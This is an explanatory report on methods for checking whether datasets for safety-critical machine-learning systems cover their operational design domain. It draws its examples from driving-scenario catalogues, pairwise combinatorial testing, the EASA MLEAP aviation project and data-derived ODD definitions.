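The catalogue described about 75 per cent of the recorded time. In the remaining quarter, there was either no other vehicle or none that fitted any of the ten categories. Adding a category for driving without a vehicle ahead would be sensible and would raise the figure to 100 per cent, but a category as broad as "driving on motorway" would also do so, without describing what happened. De Gelder and colleagues warn of this, and also point out that a program that detects scenarios where there are none will raise the figure.

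Counting vehicles also showed that the catalogue included every vehicle ahead in the same lane within 10 metres, but not every one within 15 metres, because the second vehicle ahead can be that close in a traffic jam. Coverage was much lower for vehicles in other lanes or behind. No category included a vehicle two lanes away in a main role. An experienced motorway driver might object to this omission, because vehicles on either side of an empty middle lane can move into it at the same time.

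De Gelder and colleagues leave the choice of required scores to future work. They also note that scoring high on both kinds of coverage is hard, because each rare category that developers add to describe more of the recordings creates new pairings to fill.

### What a trajectory planner had practised

A trajectory planner is a program that works out the path a vehicle should take over the next few seconds. *What Did I Learn?* (Braat, Buermann and colleagues, 2025) adapted the measure of ODD coverage to find out which road situations appeared in such a planner's training data. Two of the researchers had also worked on the measure or closely related methods at TNO, so the study is more a further development of the measure than an independent test of it.

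They represented each recorded moment as a knowledge graph, a network in which the nodes are things (a stretch of lane, a crossing, a vehicle) and the links are relations between them, such as a vehicle being on a lane. Software then searched each graph for nine patterns, including crossing an intersection, entering a roundabout and having a vehicle behind. One moment can match several patterns, and the set of patterns it matches defines its type of situation. If $c(s)$ is the number of training moments of the same type as situation $s$, and $n$ the number considered sufficient, then

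$$\text{Coverage}(s) = \frac{\min(n,\ c(s))}{n}.$$

Braat and colleagues took their data from nuPlan, a public driving dataset. They made one graph for every half second of driving, which gave 179,144 graphs for Singapore and 72,480 for Boston, or about 25 and 10 hours. The three roundabout patterns were the rarest, with 508 matches in Singapore and 219 in Boston. These counts overstate the number of separate roundabout drives, since a car that spends ten seconds on a roundabout supplies 20 graphs. Another 5,457 graphs in Singapore and 1,618 in Boston matched no pattern, including one in which the car was apparently in a car park.

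The researchers trained a neural-network planner on the Singapore data and tested it in Boston. They gave each test situation a competence score,

$$\text{Competence}(s) = \text{Coverage}(s) \times \big(1 - \text{Complexity}(s)\big),$$

where complexity rises with the variety of things in the scene, the number of obstacles such as traffic cones, the car's own speed, and the number and closeness of other road users. A common situation on a quiet road therefore scores high.

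The planner made slightly smaller errors where the score was higher. The score's correlations with four measures of error, which ranged from −0.087 to −0.103, were statistically significant, but the score accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in error. But the share of paths that ended more than 2 metres from the right place was higher for middle scores than for the lowest ones. Because the score multiplies coverage by simplicity, the result does not show that coverage alone predicts error.

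Braat and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weak link. An unfamiliar situation can be easy, as in one low-scoring case where the car only had to stay still behind another vehicle. The patterns may also leave out something that matters, perhaps the side of the road, since traffic keeps left in Singapore and right in Boston and none of the nine patterns includes this. A right turn crosses oncoming traffic in Singapore but not in Boston, so the planner's practice at intersections may have been less useful than its coverage implied. A driver who knew both cities could have pointed this out, but the researchers chose the patterns based on what their graphs already contained.

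### Covering pairs of conditions

A catalogue becomes unmanageable if every scenario has to occur in every combination of conditions. Ten operating parameters with four values each have $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ full combinations. Combinatorial testing, a method from conventional software engineering, requires only that small groups of values occur together. For pairwise coverage, every value of each parameter must occur at least once with every value of every other parameter. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each has $4 \times 4$ pairs of values, so there are only

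$$45 \times 16 = 720$$

pairs of values to cover. One test contains 45 of them. At least 16 tests are therefore necessary, and a few dozen are enough.

If two values always cause a failure when they occur together, a pairwise test set is certain to include a case that fails. It may miss a failure that requires three values together. The four tests below contain every pair of values.

| Test | Road | Time | Pedestrian's clothing |
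|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Day | Pale |
| 2 | Wet | Day | Dark |
| 3 | Dry | Night | Dark |
| 4 | Wet | Night | Pale |

But none of the four shows a pedestrian in dark clothing on a wet night, so a detector that fails only in that case passes them all.

The guarantee also depends on how someone divided the conditions into parameters. If road and time form a single parameter with four values, pairwise coverage requires all eight combinations, including the missing one. *M$^3$-Test* (2026) makes the same point about tests of models that answer questions about images.

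Testing larger groups of parameters together catches more failures but requires more tests. In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch used ten parameters to model a child crossing the road at an intersection, such as haze, street condition and the pedestrian's contrast with the background. These gave 11,520 full combinations, of which 9,216 remained after they excluded impossible ones. Covering all pairs took 21 tests, all groups of three 73, and all groups of six 1,224.

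Test sets that cover most pairs can miss many larger groups. In one example from *Combinatorial coverage examples*, a page by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), conventional tests of spacecraft control software covered 94.0 per cent of pairs but only 53.6 per cent of groups of five. IWCT's *12th International Workshop on Combinatorial Testing* (2023) likewise states that investigations of real failures show pairwise testing is usually not enough.

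Collecting data without a list is even less efficient. When Gladisch and colleagues drew 21 combinations at random from their pedestrian model, about 28 of the 321 pairs were missing, and with 50 combinations about three were. Real driving would probably miss more, because dry days are much more common than icy nights.

They also checked Cityscapes, a public dataset of street images, by recording which of 34 labels appeared in each image. The training images covered 89.8 per cent of the 2,244 possible pairs of label values, and the validation images, which contained no tunnels, covered 82.9 per cent. Three of the labels with the most missing pairs, "ego vehicle" (the recording car itself), "out of ROI" (parts of the image outside the area of interest) and "license plate", had the same value in every training image, so someone had to separate unimportant gaps caused by the labelling from gaps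 in the driving recorded.

### How experts prune the combinations

A program that generates combinations will produce some that cannot occur. *ComOpT* (2021), a tool for testing driving software in a simulator, uses rules to exclude them and then suggests the tests that would add the most coverage. It found scenarios in which the Apollo driving software hit crossing pedestrians or failed to make a simple right turn.

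Gladisch and colleagues let experts exclude combinations that are physically impossible or outside the ODD. This saves effort, but if an expert wrongly excludes a combination, the mistake won't show up, because that combination no longer counts as a gap.

In the Bosch model, Gladisch and colleagues assumed, for illustration, that a wet or icy street always shows reflections. This rule removed 2,304 full combinations, a fifth of the total, but only two of the 323 pairs, so it barely reduced the work of a pairwise test. Yet frost can make an icy road look dull, and no test set generated under this rule would include such a road.

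Experts should therefore be more willing to remove physically impossible combinations than ones that merely seem unlikely. If they remove an unlikely combination, they could record who removed it and why, as the draft medicines annex requires for excluded test data.

### Whether rare combinations deserve equal weight

Statisticians can object that pairwise coverage ignores how often combinations occur. Suppose a detector fails one of 30 pairwise tests. The test result would be the same whether the failing combination occurred on one journey in ten or one in a million. Calculating a failure rate in service also requires the frequencies, which a probabilistic model of the ODD supplies. Gladisch and colleagues accept this, and say they are interested in individual tests instead of an aggregate result.

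A single test is also weak evidence about its combination, like the single data point per cell in the collision avoidance study.

Rare combinations of conditions may be the ones that kill people. NIST's *Autonomous Systems* attributes a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode to four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, and the truck's height and angle relative to the car. A sample of ordinary driving could easily have missed that combination. According to NIST, all or nearly all failures involve no more than six factors, so covering combinations of five to seven factors can give high assurance.

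The crash supports the reply only in part. An investigator can always find several factors after a crash, and a pairwise test set might have missed this combination too. The limit of six factors is harder to rely on. Gladisch and colleagues cite a related finding from studies of spacecraft and medical software that many errors involve only one or two factors, but a neural network has no written rules that a few specific values trigger. *TestifAI* (2026) describes the idea that small groups of conditions cause most failures as an assumption of combinatorial testing. This assumption needs more evidence for learned systems.

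Combinatorial coverage is still a good way to look for failures that nobody has seen yet. NIST's white paper on combinatorial frequency differencing also describes measures of how often combinations occur in different classes of data. These are frequencies in a dataset, though, so someone still has to know how often the same combinations occur on the road.

There is also no agreed standard for how much coverage is enough. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites earlier work which found that combinatorial testing lacks a systematic way to determine a sufficient level.

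### Stop signs and railway tracks

In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, a 2024 paper for the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, Sahu and Carlan tried several measures of data quality on two systems. In their process, engineers choose a measure, add data where the dataset falls short on it, and retest the model. If performance falls, the new data have exposed a weakness and are worth keeping.

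One of the systems finds railway tracks in images. Sahu and Carlan trained it on 4,200 images from the public dataset RailSem19 and tested it on 1,000 others. The test images covered 712 of 714 pairs of labels, or 99.7 per cent. But the only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, with none for fog. When the researchers added artificial fog to every test image, the average overlap between the predicted and the true areas fell from 57.7 to 43.9 per cent.

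Sahu and Carlan chose the labels by hand, and they write that the list should include every label relevant to the operation. A train driver would probably have quickly suggested adding fog.

The other system recognises stop signs in a public collection of German traffic signs. It missed 3.33 per cent of them at first. The collection had no images with snow, and when the researchers added snow artificially, the system missed 32.6 per cent. It missed 98.33 per cent when images were altered to trigger combinations of internal signals that the test data had never produced.

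These last images are much less informative than the snow, because snow does fall on stop signs and no one showed that the altered images resemble anything a camera would record. NIST considers it far from clear that coverage of a network's internal signals has much to do with safety. Any detector will fail if an image is damaged enough, so a fall in performance doesn't by itself show that a test is useful. Sahu and Carlan say engineers should check whether artificially created inputs can occur in the ODD, and must filter suggestions such as "sunny with snow and a rainbow" by likelihood.

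Sahu and Carlan also acknowledge that a single image can satisfy the measure for a critical scenario, and suggest checking the proportions too. They used artificial snow and fog because they lacked the resources to collect real images, and they leave open whether artificial images can replace real ones. Both omissions were real, but the size of each drop in performance is uncertain because the images were artificial.

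### Who writes the catalogue

De Gelder and colleagues took their ten categories from StreetWise, their own organisation's catalogue. They suggest that other developers start from published lists and justify that their set is complete by showing how well it covers recorded driving. At Bosch, driver-assistance specialists describe the roads, and computer-vision specialists describe visual effects such as haze. Software turns their descriptions into a list of test cases, which engineers can simulate or give to data collectors. The experts thus decide what the data must contain before anyone drives.

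The experts can also extend the model later. When Gladisch and colleagues added road friction to a model of roads and lanes, they assumed that all 420 existing tests had normal friction. They then needed only 63 new tests to cover the new pairs.

ISO 21448, the main standard on hazards that arise without any fault in the system, does not settle who should do this work. According to Birkemeyer and Schaefer, it establishes scenario-based testing as the state of the art but lacks details on how to select the scenarios. A manufacturer therefore has to defend its own choice. Song, Engström and Runeson (2023) interviewed 13 people at seven companies in Sweden for *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios*, and describe identifying the relevant scenarios as a primary challenge of testing.

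Recordings can reveal some scenarios the experts forgot. Developers can look at the quarter of the motorway recordings that fitted no category, or the moments in Singapore that matched no pattern, and decide whether to add an entry for each. Software finds these moments, but a person has to tell an ordinary car park from a hazard.

Scenarios that never occurred during recording are harder to find. An event that happens on average once in 100,000 kilometres has about a two-in-three chance ($e^{-0.4} \approx 0.67$) of not occurring in 40,000 kilometres of driving. An EU project described in Connected Automated Driving's *Overview of datasets for challenging automated driving scenarios* (2026) found that public datasets have gaps for construction zones, traffic incidents and tunnels, among other settings. A developer can record more data in construction zones by sending a car there, but can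 hardly arrange a traffic incident.

Sahu and Carlan therefore propose monitoring the system in service as well. A program compares each new image with what the network processed during training and blocks the network's output if the image is too unfamiliar. In their stop-sign test with artificial snow, the system missed 7.9 per cent of signs in the images that the monitor let through, compared with 32.6 per cent without the monitor. Engineers can add any failures the monitor does not block to the next test set. A monitor that blocked almost every snowy image would also lower the miss rate, so the manufacturer needs to know how often the monitor intervenes and what the car does when it cannot rely on its camera.

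## Three aviation tasks: how well the checking methods worked

Checks on road recordings depend on labels such as "rain" or "truck", which a person or program must attach to each recording. Photographs of aircraft skin and recordings of radio calls may have few such labels. In the Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP), the safety consultancy Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis looked for methods to help applicants judge such data too. The EU funded the work with €1.475 million from May 2022 to May 2024 (EASA, 2024).

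The partners' final report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), gives their views, which may differ from the agency's. They reviewed more than 80 publications and shortlisted 20 methods and tools to try. Few of these measure completeness or representativeness directly, so the team often had to adapt methods or tools built for other purposes.

### The tasks and their data

The speech task is to transcribe air traffic controllers' instructions with a word error rate of 10 per cent, or roughly one mistake in every ten words. The system has to cope with noise, fast speech, and French and Chinese accents. Airbus supplied 150 hours of recordings with these two accents. Four public collections add about 34 hours, but EASA lists no Chinese accents for any of them. A developer who used only the public recordings would therefore miss an accent the system must handle, and an inventory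 of the recordings is enough to show this.

The final report also lists uneven numbers of male and female voices among the known difficulties. The speaker's role matters too. Controllers should start an instruction with the aircraft's call sign and pilots should end their reply with it, but some pilots put it first. A collection of mostly controllers' speech would contain few examples of pilots doing this.

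The inspection task is to find dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft skin. Airbus provided 28 training images showing 440 lightning strikes and 3,659 showing 1,225 dents. The lightning images average 16 strikes each, so the 440 examples share only 28 combinations of camera position and lighting. The operational design domain (ODD) includes indoor and outdoor photographs, but the images were not labelled as either, so no method could check that condition until someone labelled them. Labelling would take one person about ten hours at ten seconds per image.

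The collision avoidance task is to tell a drone which way to turn. An existing design looks up the answer in 2 gigabytes of tables with 600 million entries, which developers want to replace with a smaller neural network. The tables are a good test of a checking method because they define the whole ODD, so the method should find them complete.

The team first tried most methods on simpler stand-in data, such as photographs of weeds, handwritten digits, household voice commands and the passenger list of the *Titanic*. Most of the results below come from these trials, so they show how the methods behave but do not establish whether the aviation data are adequate.

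| Method | Data it suits | What a person has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Tables of numbers | How to scale the columns and what a gap in the plot means |
| Search for uncovered combinations | Tables with few columns | The categories and the minimum count |
| Entropy | Any data with something to count | What to count |
| Similarity of embeddings | Any data in principle, but no useful result for speech | Which model supplies the embeddings |
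| Neuron coverage | Any data a neural network can process | When a neuron counts as active |
| Feature-space measures | Any classification task | Which cases count as borderline |
| Risk-based approach | Any data with a known target population | The population, its relevant groups and what is sufficient |

### Methods for tables

Principal component analysis reduces a table with many columns to a few new ones that people can plot. Each new column is a weighted sum of the old ones,

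$$z = a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 + \dots + a_kx_k,$$

with weights chosen so that $z$ varies as much as possible. The team hoped that complete data would appear as an even cloud of points, and that a hole in the cloud would indicate missing data.

Only half of the plot of the collision avoidance data was even. The other half consisted of vertical lines with clear gaps between them. The first new column contained practically all the variation, so the second added almost nothing. The team considered the result inconclusive and still had to check whether the columns were on comparable scales.

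The columns' different scales could explain much of it. The distance between the aircraft ranges up to 60,760 feet, while the speeds reach 1,200 feet per second and the angles run from −3.14 to 3.14. If each column's values are spread evenly over its range, distance accounts for more than 99.9 per cent of the combined variation in distance, speeds and angles. Without rescaling, the first new column would then consist almost entirely of distance. The table contains only 39 different distances, so the gaps might be the spaces between them.

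The team found these 39 values by counting the distinct values in each column, which was more informative than the plot. The project's description of the tables allows nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, but the data contain ten. Someone who knows the tables should be able to explain the difference. The German collision avoidance studies later counted data in cells, which gives engineers a list of missing situations instead of a picture to interpret.

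The plot for a second dataset, with 13,910 measurements from gas sensors, looked closer to what was expected. Readings for ethylene formed a tight cluster, while those for acetone were widely scattered, although acetone had the most measurements. The team thought this probably didn't mean that acetone data were missing. A gas with varied readings will look sparse however many measurements there are, and only someone who knows the sensors can tell whether that variation is normal.

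A search for uncovered combinations gives a more definite answer. The user sets a minimum count, $t$, and a combination of values is uncovered if fewer than $t$ data points match it. The search lists only the broadest uncovered combinations, those for which every more general combination matches at least $t$ data points.

The team tried this on the 891 *Titanic* passengers, using their sex, travel class and survival. With a minimum count of $t = 223$, a quarter of the passengers, male survivors are an uncovered combination because there were only 109 of them, although there were 577 men and 342 survivors. With $t = 446$, survivors as a whole fall below the minimum, so the search lists "survivors" and no longer lists male survivors separately.

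The same search would find the gap in the invented camera supplier's delivery, which had 900 wet images, 100 night images and no wet nights. It would list wet nights if the minimum were set at 50 images, but only "night" if it were set at 500, and a developer might then order more images of dry nights. The team suggested automatically running the search with several different minimums, which would reduce this risk.

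The number of combinations limits the method to fairly small tables. A search pattern can fix any value in a column or leave the column open, so a column with $c$ values offers $c+1$ options. The three *Titanic* columns give $3 \times 4 \times 3 = 36$ patterns. The eight columns of the collision avoidance data give about 4.7 billion. A well-designed search can skip many of them. The team planned to group the values into bins first but did not reach that step in the first round of experiments. Photographs have no such columns unless someone labels them.

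### Methods for images and speech

Entropy measures how evenly data are spread over a set of categories. If $p_i$ is the share of category $i$, then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

Shannon entropy is zero if everything falls in one category and reaches its maximum if all categories are equally common. The team checked its program on a public collection of small photographs, divided into groups that each had five equally common kinds of object. Every group scored $\log_2 5 = 2.32$, the maximum for five categories.

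The entropy score for the aircraft images depends on whether one counts individual strikes and dents or the images that show them. Counting 440 lightning strikes and 1,225 dents gives 0.83 out of a possible 1, which looks fairly balanced. Counting the 28 lightning images and the 3,659 dent images gives 0.06. The second figure is a better warning, because strikes in the same photograph have so much in common. But entropy is highest when the classes are equal in size, and an inspector may see far more dents than lightning damage. A low score is therefore a reason to check how common each kind of damage is in service, though it does not prove that the data are unrepresentative.

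The MLEAP researchers also calculated the entropy of the pixels within each image, using photographs from two teams in a weed-detection contest. One team had used an ordinary colour camera and the other a camera that produced false colours. The entropies were similar, and the researchers concluded that one team's data could be considered representative of the other's. This is weak evidence, because shuffling all the pixels in a photograph leaves its entropy unchanged, so a picture of a weed and a meaningless pattern can have the same entropy. The researchers did not train a detector on one team's images and test it on the other's, which would have been a more direct check.

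For speech, the team tried to measure how similar two sets of recordings are. It used existing neural networks to turn each recording into an embedding, a list or table of numbers that represents it. It then calculated a score for how similar the embeddings in one set were to those in the other.

The first test used three recordings and an exact copy of each, so the score should have been 1. Three runs gave 0.85, 0.88 and 0.66, apparently because the network produced different embeddings each time it processed the same recording. The team replaced the network with three others and compared commands with the same meaning but different wording, such as "Fetch my shoes" and "Go get me my shoes". Over ten runs, the three networks averaged 86, 66 and 52 per cent. Single runs with the best network ranged from 76 to 91 per cent.

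An applicant could not set a sensible pass mark for such a score, because the choice of network affects it more than many real differences between datasets might. Comparing three recordings with three others also took ten minutes on a laptop, so the team considered the method impractical for datasets of a realistic size. Simpler measures of distance did not reliably match the commands either. Newer speech models may represent meaning better, so these results do not rule out the approach. For now, an air traffic specialist would learn more about what the data lack from a table of hours by accent, gender and role.

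Cleanlab, an existing software tool, was more useful for finding individual bad examples. In 60,000 images of handwritten digits, it flagged 2,602 outliers, 722 near-duplicates (which inflate any count of images) and 120 possible labelling errors. Some of the suspected errors were real, including a 7 labelled as a 4.

Cleanlab relies on a trained model to decide which images are alike. When the team repeated the analysis with a model that was right 75 per cent of the time instead of 97, the tool presented ones and zeros as near-duplicates, and most of its warnings reflected the model's mistakes. It also flagged one image as not independent of the others, which the researchers considered impossible for this collection. A person therefore has to look at the flagged images before removing any. If the outliers show rare conditions that the ODD includes, removing them would make the dataset less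 complete.

### Measurements inside a trained model

Neuron coverage is the share of a neural network's internal units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold when the network processes an input. The idea comes from conventional software testing, where engineers check which lines of code a test has run. If two datasets activate a network differently, one may contain something the other lacks.

The team compared the test images with 6,000 digit images set aside from the training data. Coverage was almost the same for both at every threshold. This suggests that the two sets are alike, but they could still have the same gaps.

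Images that the network classified wrongly activated more neurons on average than images it classified correctly, for thresholds between about 0.3 and 0.5. High coverage is therefore not a sign that the network handles an input well. The difference nearly disappeared at lower and higher thresholds, so a developer who chose a different threshold could miss it. These results support NIST's doubts about coverage of internal signals.

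Feature-space measures use the network's internal representation of the data. One checks whether every category has the same number of examples, with 1 as the ideal score. In the training data, the digit 1 scored 1.12 and the digit 5 scored 0.90. The team noted that forcing equal numbers can conflict with the proportions found in operation. Another measures how many examples lie close to the centre of their category, but the team found its results hard to use.

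Borderline cases were more informative. For each image, the network gives every digit a score and picks the highest. From the distributions of the highest and second-highest scores, the team judged that images with scores between 4 and 6 were borderline. It then counted which pairs of digits the network nearly confused. Images classified as the digit 4 or 6 were close to more of the other digits in the test data than in the training data, which gave the team a specific group of images to inspect.

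An aircraft inspector could use the same method to review photographs that a network rates about equally likely to show a dent or undamaged skin. If most show wet panels, the developer may need more photographs of wet panels. But a network can also be wrong with high confidence about a condition missing from its training data, and the method would not select those photographs.

In the *MLEAP Final Report*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues say the methods help structure an assessment but give "fuzzy" information. They found no single method sufficient and want experts to analyze the results rigorously. They propose using the ODD to write data requirements before collecting data, then using the trained model to find weaknesses in the dataset. This order makes sense because a model trained on incomplete data is a poor guide to what the data lack. In 2026, Werner and colleagues still found no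 regulatory guidance on such methods.

### The distribution discriminator

A developer may also want to judge a single input, for example to decide whether a photograph belongs in the dataset at all. EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, which develops flight control software, proposed a distribution discriminator for this. It is a function $D$ that should accept data from the ODD and reject data from outside it:

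$$D(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to the ODD} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) explain in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* that such a check matters because a developer can guarantee a model's performance on new inputs only if those inputs fit the distribution the developer identified from the requirements. Their example is a camera system that detects other aircraft. If its ODD is daytime flight in clear air, the discriminator should reject an image taken inside a cloud, and the system can then warn the pilot instead of reporting no aircraft.

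A discriminator is easy to write when it only has to check a few numbers. The one that found many runway images outside the approach cone compared each aircraft's position and attitude with fixed limits. Nobody can write such limits for every pixel pattern that fog produces, so a discriminator for image content usually has to learn from examples.

One candidate for this is surprise adequacy, which EASA's report on MLEAP describes among methods for finding unusual cases. A program compares the network's internal response to a new image with its responses to the training images. It finds the closest training image in the category that the network predicts, at distance $a$. It then measures the distance $b$ from that training image to the closest one in any other category. The score is $a/b$, and a high score means that the image is unfamiliar. Someone still has to decide what score is too high.

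Even a good discriminator can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 10,000 images come from outside the ODD. The discriminator rejects 99 per cent of these and wrongly rejects 1 per cent of the others. It then rejects about 110 images, of which only about 10 are outside the ODD. A developer who deleted all 110 would lose about 100 valid images, which might well be the most unusual ones.

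Gaps in a learned discriminator's examples also affect its judgments. If the examples include no wet nights, it may reject wet nights as unfamiliar even though they belong to the ODD. In service this could be the safe response, since the model was not trained on them either. As a check on the dataset it would be misleading, because it would flag for exclusion exactly the images that are missing.

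A discriminator also cannot show that a dataset is complete. If a developer submits 10,000 photographs of dry days, a perfect discriminator accepts every one. Someone has to compare the whole dataset with the ODD to notice that it covers only dry days.

### Comparing the data with a target population

The risk-based approach starts from the people or things that the system will meet in operation. The MLEAP team took it from a framework by BSA, a software industry group, for managing bias in AI, and turned two of the framework's checkpoints into criteria. The proportions of groups in the training data must be reasonably similar to those in the target population, and every relevant group within that population must have enough examples.

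The team tested the criteria on the weed photographs, with European fields as the target. A published survey lists 281 weed species spreading in Europe, from 48 plant families. The dataset has four named species, each from a different family, or 8 per cent of the families and 1.4 per cent of the species. Two of the five largest families are missing. The team concluded that the dataset failed both criteria.

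The names in this list of missing families came from the survey, so no method that looks only at the dataset could have produced it. The calculation is simple, and most of the work is finding a reliable description of the target. The team only partly managed this, because it found no figures for how many plants of each family grow in European fields and so could not compare proportions properly.

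Instead, the team tried the survey's ratings of how invasive each family is. Amaranthaceae supplied 49 per cent of the plants in the dataset and had a rating of 2.3, while the grasses supplied 8 per cent and had a rating of 2.2. Such similar ratings did not justify including about six times as many Amaranthaceae as grasses, though an invasive plant is not necessarily common in a particular field. The team called its own reasoning highly speculative and wrote that it could not replace an expert's analysis.

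The verdict also depends on the target being Europe. A farmer who grows maize in one region may meet only a dozen of the 281 species, and an agronomist could say which. For that farmer, a dataset with four species might be much closer to sufficient. The words "reasonably" and "enough" in the criteria leave this judgement open. The team considered that right, as long as the expert can justify the judgement to an auditor.

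The team also applied the approach to 8,338 recordings of 400 people speaking on French radio and television. It treated them as training data for a system that helps police compare a suspect's voice with a recording. The target population was suspects arrested in France, and the team chose gender, age and profession as the features to compare. It had to look up ages and professions on the internet, and many were missing. A forensic speech specialist would probably have added regional accent and the quality of telephone recordings, since broadcasters use good microphones and recorded evidence may come from a phone.

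## Deriving the operating conditions from the data instead of from experts

Every check so far starts from conditions a person has named, such as rain, dents or regional accents. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper for the SAFECOMP 2024 conference, Ryan and McDermid argue that people describe a domain in human categories, but a neural network works on arrays of numbers. They conclude that a dataset can satisfy every item on an expert's list and still leave gaps for the model. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center have since proposed a method that derives the ODD from the data.

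### The objection to human categories

Ryan and McDermid accept that human descriptions work for conventional equipment. Engineers can build a component for a range of temperatures, and a thermometer shows when the temperature leaves that range. A human operator also understands the conditions much as the designers do and can step in, whereas a neural network has no such understanding.

Their first example is a photograph of street art on a building, which an object detector labelled as a bus. The second is a fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, in which an automated test car failed to recognise a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The car repeatedly reclassified the pedestrian, lost information about the person's path and did not warn the distracted safety driver. The street art supports the argument better, because few experts would think to list murals among the conditions for detecting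 buses. A person pushing a bicycle is a familiar category that a road safety specialist could have put in the data requirements.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates the mismatch with a traffic sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD, so the developer hasn't promised that the detector will work on it. The model can also get a European sign wrong because it failed to learn it, even though that sign is inside the ODD. Counting training images might not reveal this failure, because the data could contain plenty of examples of that sign.

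Ryan and McDermid would still use a human description of the operating conditions to design the system. After training, engineers would probe the model to find the conditions it can actually handle and compare these with the description. For each gap, they would first look for a remedy elsewhere in the system. They would retrain only if the risk were severe and they had no better option, partly because retraining can shift the model's real limits and force them to revise the safety analysis.

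Ryan and McDermid admit they do not know how feasible this is. One obstacle is translating what engineers find inside the model into terms a safety analyst can use. If a drone's camera system fails on a certain pattern of pixels, someone still has to work out that the pattern is salt on a wet landing pad, so the process would still need human categories at the end.

### Building an ODD from records

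Christensen, Hoemann and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, start from a different difficulty. Experts can often state the range of each operating parameter, but they may be unable to say how the parameters depend on one another, especially where weather is involved. The method, published in January 2026 and since revised, tries to learn these dependencies from records of operating conditions:

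1. Engineers treat each record as a point, with one coordinate for each parameter. They set aside any records that they know to be outside the ODD.
2. A program places a kernel around each remaining record. This is a smooth function that equals 1 at the record and falls towards zero with distance.
3. The program sets the width of each kernel from the distance to the nearest other record. Isolated records get narrower kernels, because they are more likely to be outliers.
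4. It combines the kernels into one score between 0 and 1, called the affinity. A condition belongs to the derived ODD if its affinity reaches a chosen threshold.
5. If a record from outside the ODD scores too high, the program narrows the kernels that contribute most to its score.

For a single parameter, the kernel around record $x_i$ with width $s_i$ is

$$a_i(x) = e^{-(x-x_i)^2/(2s_i^2)},$$

and the combined affinity is

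$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \big(1 - a_i(x)\big).$$

Suppose two records show another aircraft 500 and 750 feet above one's own, and both kernels have a width of 100 feet. At 600 feet, the kernels give 0.61 and 0.32, so the affinity is $1 - 0.39 \times 0.68 = 0.73$. At 1,000 feet, the affinity is 0.04. With a threshold of 0.5, the derived ODD includes 600 feet and excludes 1,000 feet.

The same records always produce the same ODD, whatever their order. For certification, this is an advantage over a boundary drawn by a neural network, which could change each time someone retrained the network.

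### When two ODDs count as equal

In the January version, two ODDs are equal if they generate the same data. Suppose, to adapt one of the researchers' examples, that two aircraft each fly between 0 and 1 kilometre above the ground and the system records only the difference between their heights. The recorded differences range from −1 to 1 kilometre. A second ODD might limit only that difference and allow any height, and it would count as equal because it generates the same records. Yet it permits flight at 10 kilometres, where aircraft generally climb more slowly. Christensen and colleagues accept this because nobody can settle such differences in meaning from observations alone, though a pilot could settle this one by stating the permitted heights.

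The revised version uses a notion of similarity and proves a more careful result, that the volume of conditions on which the derived and hidden ODDs disagree shrinks to zero as the number of records grows. The proof assumes that the hidden ODD is bounded, that its boundary is not too irregular, and that the records are independent samples drawn uniformly from the whole hidden ODD. The kernels must also narrow as records accumulate.

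Assuming that every condition in the hidden ODD is equally likely to enter the records removes most of the practical problem, because a large enough dataset will then include wet nights without anyone deliberately collecting them. But real records depend on routes, timetables and the habits of whoever collected them. The result might still hold if sampling is uneven, but it cannot cover conditions that had no chance of being recorded.

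### How well the derived ODD matched a known one

Christensen and colleagues first drew up to 10,000 random records from a known ODD with two parameters, shaped like a square with one corner cut off. They scored the derived ODD against the true one and against the convex hull of the records, which is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. The two sets of scores agreed closely, with $R^2$ values of about 0.99, where 1 means perfect agreement. In January, Christensen and colleagues concluded that the method works. But these values show only that the hull was a good substitute for the true ODD for scoring the method, which is unsurprising because the true ODD had no dents or holes. In the revised version of the paper, the two sets of precision scores no longer agreed when there were 50 records or fewer.

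The revised version adds harder shapes. The table gives the overlap with the true ODD (the shared area divided by the combined area) for 1,000 records.

| Shape of the true ODD | Derived ODD | Convex hull |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate discs | 0.855 | 0.488 |
| Curved band | 0.775 | 0.338 |
| Ring with a small hole | 0.892 | 0.898 |

The kernels exclude large gaps in the data that a hull would include. With five parameters, however, the derived ODD wrongly accepted 86 per cent of the test points outside the true ODD at a threshold of 0.5. This happens because tiny affinities add up. For example, 1,000 records that each contribute 0.001 give a combined affinity of 0.63. A stricter threshold reduces the problem, but a standard statistical model built from several bell curves distinguished points inside the ODD from those outside slightly better on all five test shapes. Christensen and colleagues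 don't claim the best accuracy, and emphasise that their method is reproducible.

They also tested the method on simulated encounters for the vertical and horizontal collision avoidance systems. From 622,110 records of vertical encounters, the method derived an ODD that lay almost entirely inside the known one but included only 63.3 per cent of it. From 385,925 records for the horizontal system, it derived an ODD that included 65.5 per cent of the known one. These results used a threshold close to zero, so a stricter threshold would have left out more of the known ODD.

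Christensen and colleagues attribute the missing third to conditions that the simulated flights never reached. Their repeat of the vertical test with two random selections of only 5,000 records supports this. The share was still about 63 per cent, so collecting 124 times as many records from the same source had added almost nothing to it.

### What a boundary around the data leaves out

The researchers could calculate the missing third only because someone had already written down the ODD. Without that description, they would have had only the derived ODD to check the data against, and a dataset always passes a completeness check against an ODD derived from it.

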